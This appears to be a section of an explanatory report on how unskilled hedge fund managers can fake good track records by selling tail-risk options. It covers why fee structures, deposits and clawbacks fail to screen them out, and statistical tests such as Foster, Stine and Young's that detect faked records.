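The report has so far assumed that managers don't deliberately choose the probability distribution of their returns. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) studies managers who can. The method below comes from an earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007). Ignoring interest, a manager without skill who has $100 million and wants to show a gain of 10% over Treasury bills can do the following.

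1. He picks an event with a chance of about 1 in 11, such as a sharp fall in share prices before the end of the year.
2. He sells 110 million options that each pay the buyer $1 if the event happens. At a fair price of about 9 cents each, they bring in $10 million.
3. He puts the whole $110 million into Treasury bills, which is enough to pay every buyer.
4. If the event doesn't happen, the fund keeps the $110 million and has gained 10%. If it does, the buyers take everything.

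The fund has $110 million with probability 1/1.1 and nothing otherwise, which averages $100 million. The bet is fair, and the investors gain nothing from it on average. But about 62 in 100 managers who do this every year will show five perfect years, since $(1/1.1)^5 = 0.62$. More generally, a manager without skill can produce any series of yearly growth factors $x_1, \dots, x_T$ relative to the benchmark, none of them below 1, with probability at least

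$$\frac{1}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T}.$$

An unskilled manager can produce good returns without knowing how a skilled manager would earn them. He can also vary his target return from year to year, so an uneven record is no better evidence of skill than a smooth one.

A skilled manager who reliably earns 10% is certain to produce the record. Each good year therefore multiplies the odds that a manager is skilled by only 1.1, while each success in the earlier trial multiplied the contractor's odds by four. The table assumes that one manager in ten is skilled and the rest are mimics.

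| Years of 10% | Chance that a mimic shows this record | Probability that a manager with this record is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 15% |
| 10 | 39% | 22% |
| 20 | 15% | 43% |
| 30 | 6% | 66% |

Real versions would be less obvious. Foster and Young cite an example by Andrew Lo, in which a manager sells insurance against falls of more than about 7% in the S&P 500 over the next one to three months. Other researchers found that many hedge funds have payoffs resembling this strategy's, though that doesn't prove the managers intended it. A manager may sincerely believe he has found an edge, but that doesn't reduce his investors' losses.

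Career pressure can push unskilled managers towards such bets. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (2015) describes a model by Dasgupta and Prat in which only skilled managers trade when managers don't worry about their reputations. If reputation matters to them, unskilled managers may also have to trade to stand out.

### Why pay cannot keep mimics out

Hedge funds commonly charge 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the gain over a benchmark. Suppose a $100 million fund beats a safe return of 5% by 10% a year for ten years. A skilled manager would collect about $74 million in fees, and a mimic can expect about $42 million. (Foster and Young put the skilled manager's fees above $80 million, because they apply a percentage of the fund's opening value to its closing value.)

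The obvious remedy is to make the manager pay when the fund crashes. Suppose he places a deposit $D$ in an account that earns the safe return, and receives $P$ for completing the record. Let $G$ be the growth of one dollar over the whole record, relative to the safe asset.

- **The skilled manager** could invest $D$ himself and end up with $DG$. He accepts the contract only if $D + P$ is more than $DG$, so $P$ must exceed $D(G-1)$.
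- **The mimic** completes the record with probability $1/G$ and otherwise loses the deposit. He accepts if $P/G$ is more than $D(1 - 1/G)$, so $P$ must again exceed $D(G-1)$.

For five years at 10%, $G$ is 1.61, so both managers want at least $6.1 million for leaving a $10 million deposit idle. A contract that deters the mimic also deters the skilled manager, because a skilled manager gives up more by leaving money idle.

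Foster and Young concluded that no pay scheme based only on returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled mimics. They assume that investors cannot see the manager's positions, that he can trade options at fair prices, and that he cares only about his average earnings. The last assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because a cautious mimic could reduce his risk by running several funds under separate names with independent bets.

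The usual reforms change little.

- **High-water marks** don't hold a mimic back, because his fund sets a new peak every year until it crashes.
- **Deferred bonuses** make him wait. If the 20% comes only after ten years, he gets about $43 million if the fund survives, which has a 39% chance, so the bonus is worth about $17 million on average. (*The Hedge Fund Game* gives the $43 million itself as the expected value.) With about $24 million in annual fees he still expects $41 million, because the fund's growth makes up for the risk that he never collects.
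- **A stake of his own** in the fund costs him nothing on average, since the bet is fair.
- **Clawbacks** take back bonuses after a later loss, which makes those bonuses a kind of deposit.

According to *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, deferring performance fees or clawing them back will not prevent unskilled managers from gaming them unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies.

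### Limiting losses without finding the skilled

Rules such as EXP3 and MonoBandit limit the principal's external regret for any returns, including a mimic's, even though she cannot tell a mimic from a skilled manager. These results are compatible because they concern different bets. In the regret results, each return lies between −1 and 1 and the principal stakes the same amount in every round, so her total is a sum. In a hedge fund, gains stay invested, so her total is a product, and a year in which the fund loses everything also wipes out all earlier gains.

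One dollar left in the fund grows to $117 after 50 perfect years at 10%. A mimic has only a 0.85% chance of getting that far, but compounding makes the payoff large enough that its expected value is exactly the dollar he started with. If the principal instead stakes one dollar a year and takes out the gains, 50 perfect years bring her $5, and the expected value is about 4 cents.

Fixed stakes also reduce what a mimic can earn. Under the endowment's tabs, with a 10% share and 10,000 rounds, a manager who reliably returns 0.1 per round earns 100. A mimic who gains 0.1 or loses 1 each round earns about 1.3 on average, and one who bets his whole stake on a coin toss every round earns only about 4. But over five rounds, the first mimic's expected pay is 62% of the skilled manager's, so mimicking skill is still profitable under a short contract.

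A principal can cap her losses with a much cruder rule: drop any manager whose total falls below −2. Each manager can then cost her at most 3 stakes, and ten managers at most 30. But she may drop a skilled manager after bad luck and keep a mimic who has not crashed yet. The regret guarantee doesn't identify skill either, since it compares her return with that of the highest-returning manager, who may well be a lucky mimic.

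### Deposits that go to a rival

The deposit argument treats each manager's contract separately. In *Transferable Deposits as a Screening Mechanism*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2018) instead propose pooling the deposits of competing managers and dividing them by relative performance. The skilled manager still gives up what he could have earned on his own deposit, but he can now expect to win some of his unskilled rival's. The rival expects to lose money and stays out. The investor then gives the whole fund to the remaining manager, who needs no deposit and earns a fixed share.

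The scheme works only if no manager can more than double his money in a single period. Otherwise, the rival's entire deposit may not cover the gain that a skilled manager forgoes on his own. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that if one manager can more than double the fund while the other loses everything, no contract based on their returns can separate them. They consider this restriction mild in practice, because an investor can shorten the period. Their basic model also assumes that the managers are indifferent to risk and know each other's expected returns.

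Lagziel and Lehrer compare the idea to Warren Buffett's ten-year bet that an index fund would beat five hedge funds chosen by the firm Protégé Partners. The index fund returned 7.1% a year, and the hedge funds returned 2.2%. Lagziel and Lehrer also cite He and colleagues (2015), who showed that an investor can screen out weak managers if she can monitor them and close a fund once its losses reach a set limit.

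### Tests for faked records

The t-test fails against a mimic. Five identical gains of 10% have no variation, so the t-statistic is infinite. Foster, Stine and Young built a test that accounts for the hidden crash.

1. Subtract the safe return from the fund's return in each period.
2. Remove the part that follows the market.
3. Compound what is left, starting from 1.
4. Divide 1 by the final value. The result is the *p-value*, an upper limit on how often a manager without skill would do this well.

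The last step uses Markov's inequality, under which a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. Five perfect years at 10% give a final value of 1.61 and a p-value of 0.62, which equals the mimic's chance of success. The p-value falls below 5% only after 32 such years.

It is hard for an honest manager with modest returns to pass this test. The manager who beats the index by 2 points a year, with a standard deviation of 4, would typically have a total of only about 1.4 after 16 years. Foster and colleagues magnify the returns, as if the investor had borrowed to buy more. At 12.5 times the original returns, this manager's total typically reaches 20 after about 24 years, while a mimic's crash still takes the total to zero. For returns that follow a standard pattern with known variance, they find that the test loses less than 30% of the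 t-test's power at the 1% level. *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* (2012) proposes another test that corrects for losses that have not happened yet. It assumes only that, without skill, the expected excess return is zero whatever has happened before.

Foster and colleagues applied their test to Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett's company, and got a p-value of 0.00095. But they had picked Berkshire because it had done well. Treating it as the best of 500 shares multiplies the p-value by 500, to 0.475, which is no evidence of skill.

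Mimics stay in the market even when they rarely pass the test, because they lose little by trying. Foster and Young note that a manager whose fund crashes can open another under a new name. If 1,000 mimics try, about 50 will pass at the 5% level. Applying the same correction for 1,000 candidates raises the required final value from 20 to 20,000, which takes 104 years to reach at 10% a year.

### Disclosure as a signal

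In a model by Gervais and Strobl, which Yan (2020) summarises in *Discussion of The Industrial Organization of Money Management*, managers of medium ability distinguish themselves by showing investors what they hold, and they earn higher fees. The best managers avoid disclosure because it is costly, and rely instead on an initial screening that catches some of the worst. The worst managers who pass the screening also keep their holdings secret, so a secretive manager may be one of the best or one of the worst.
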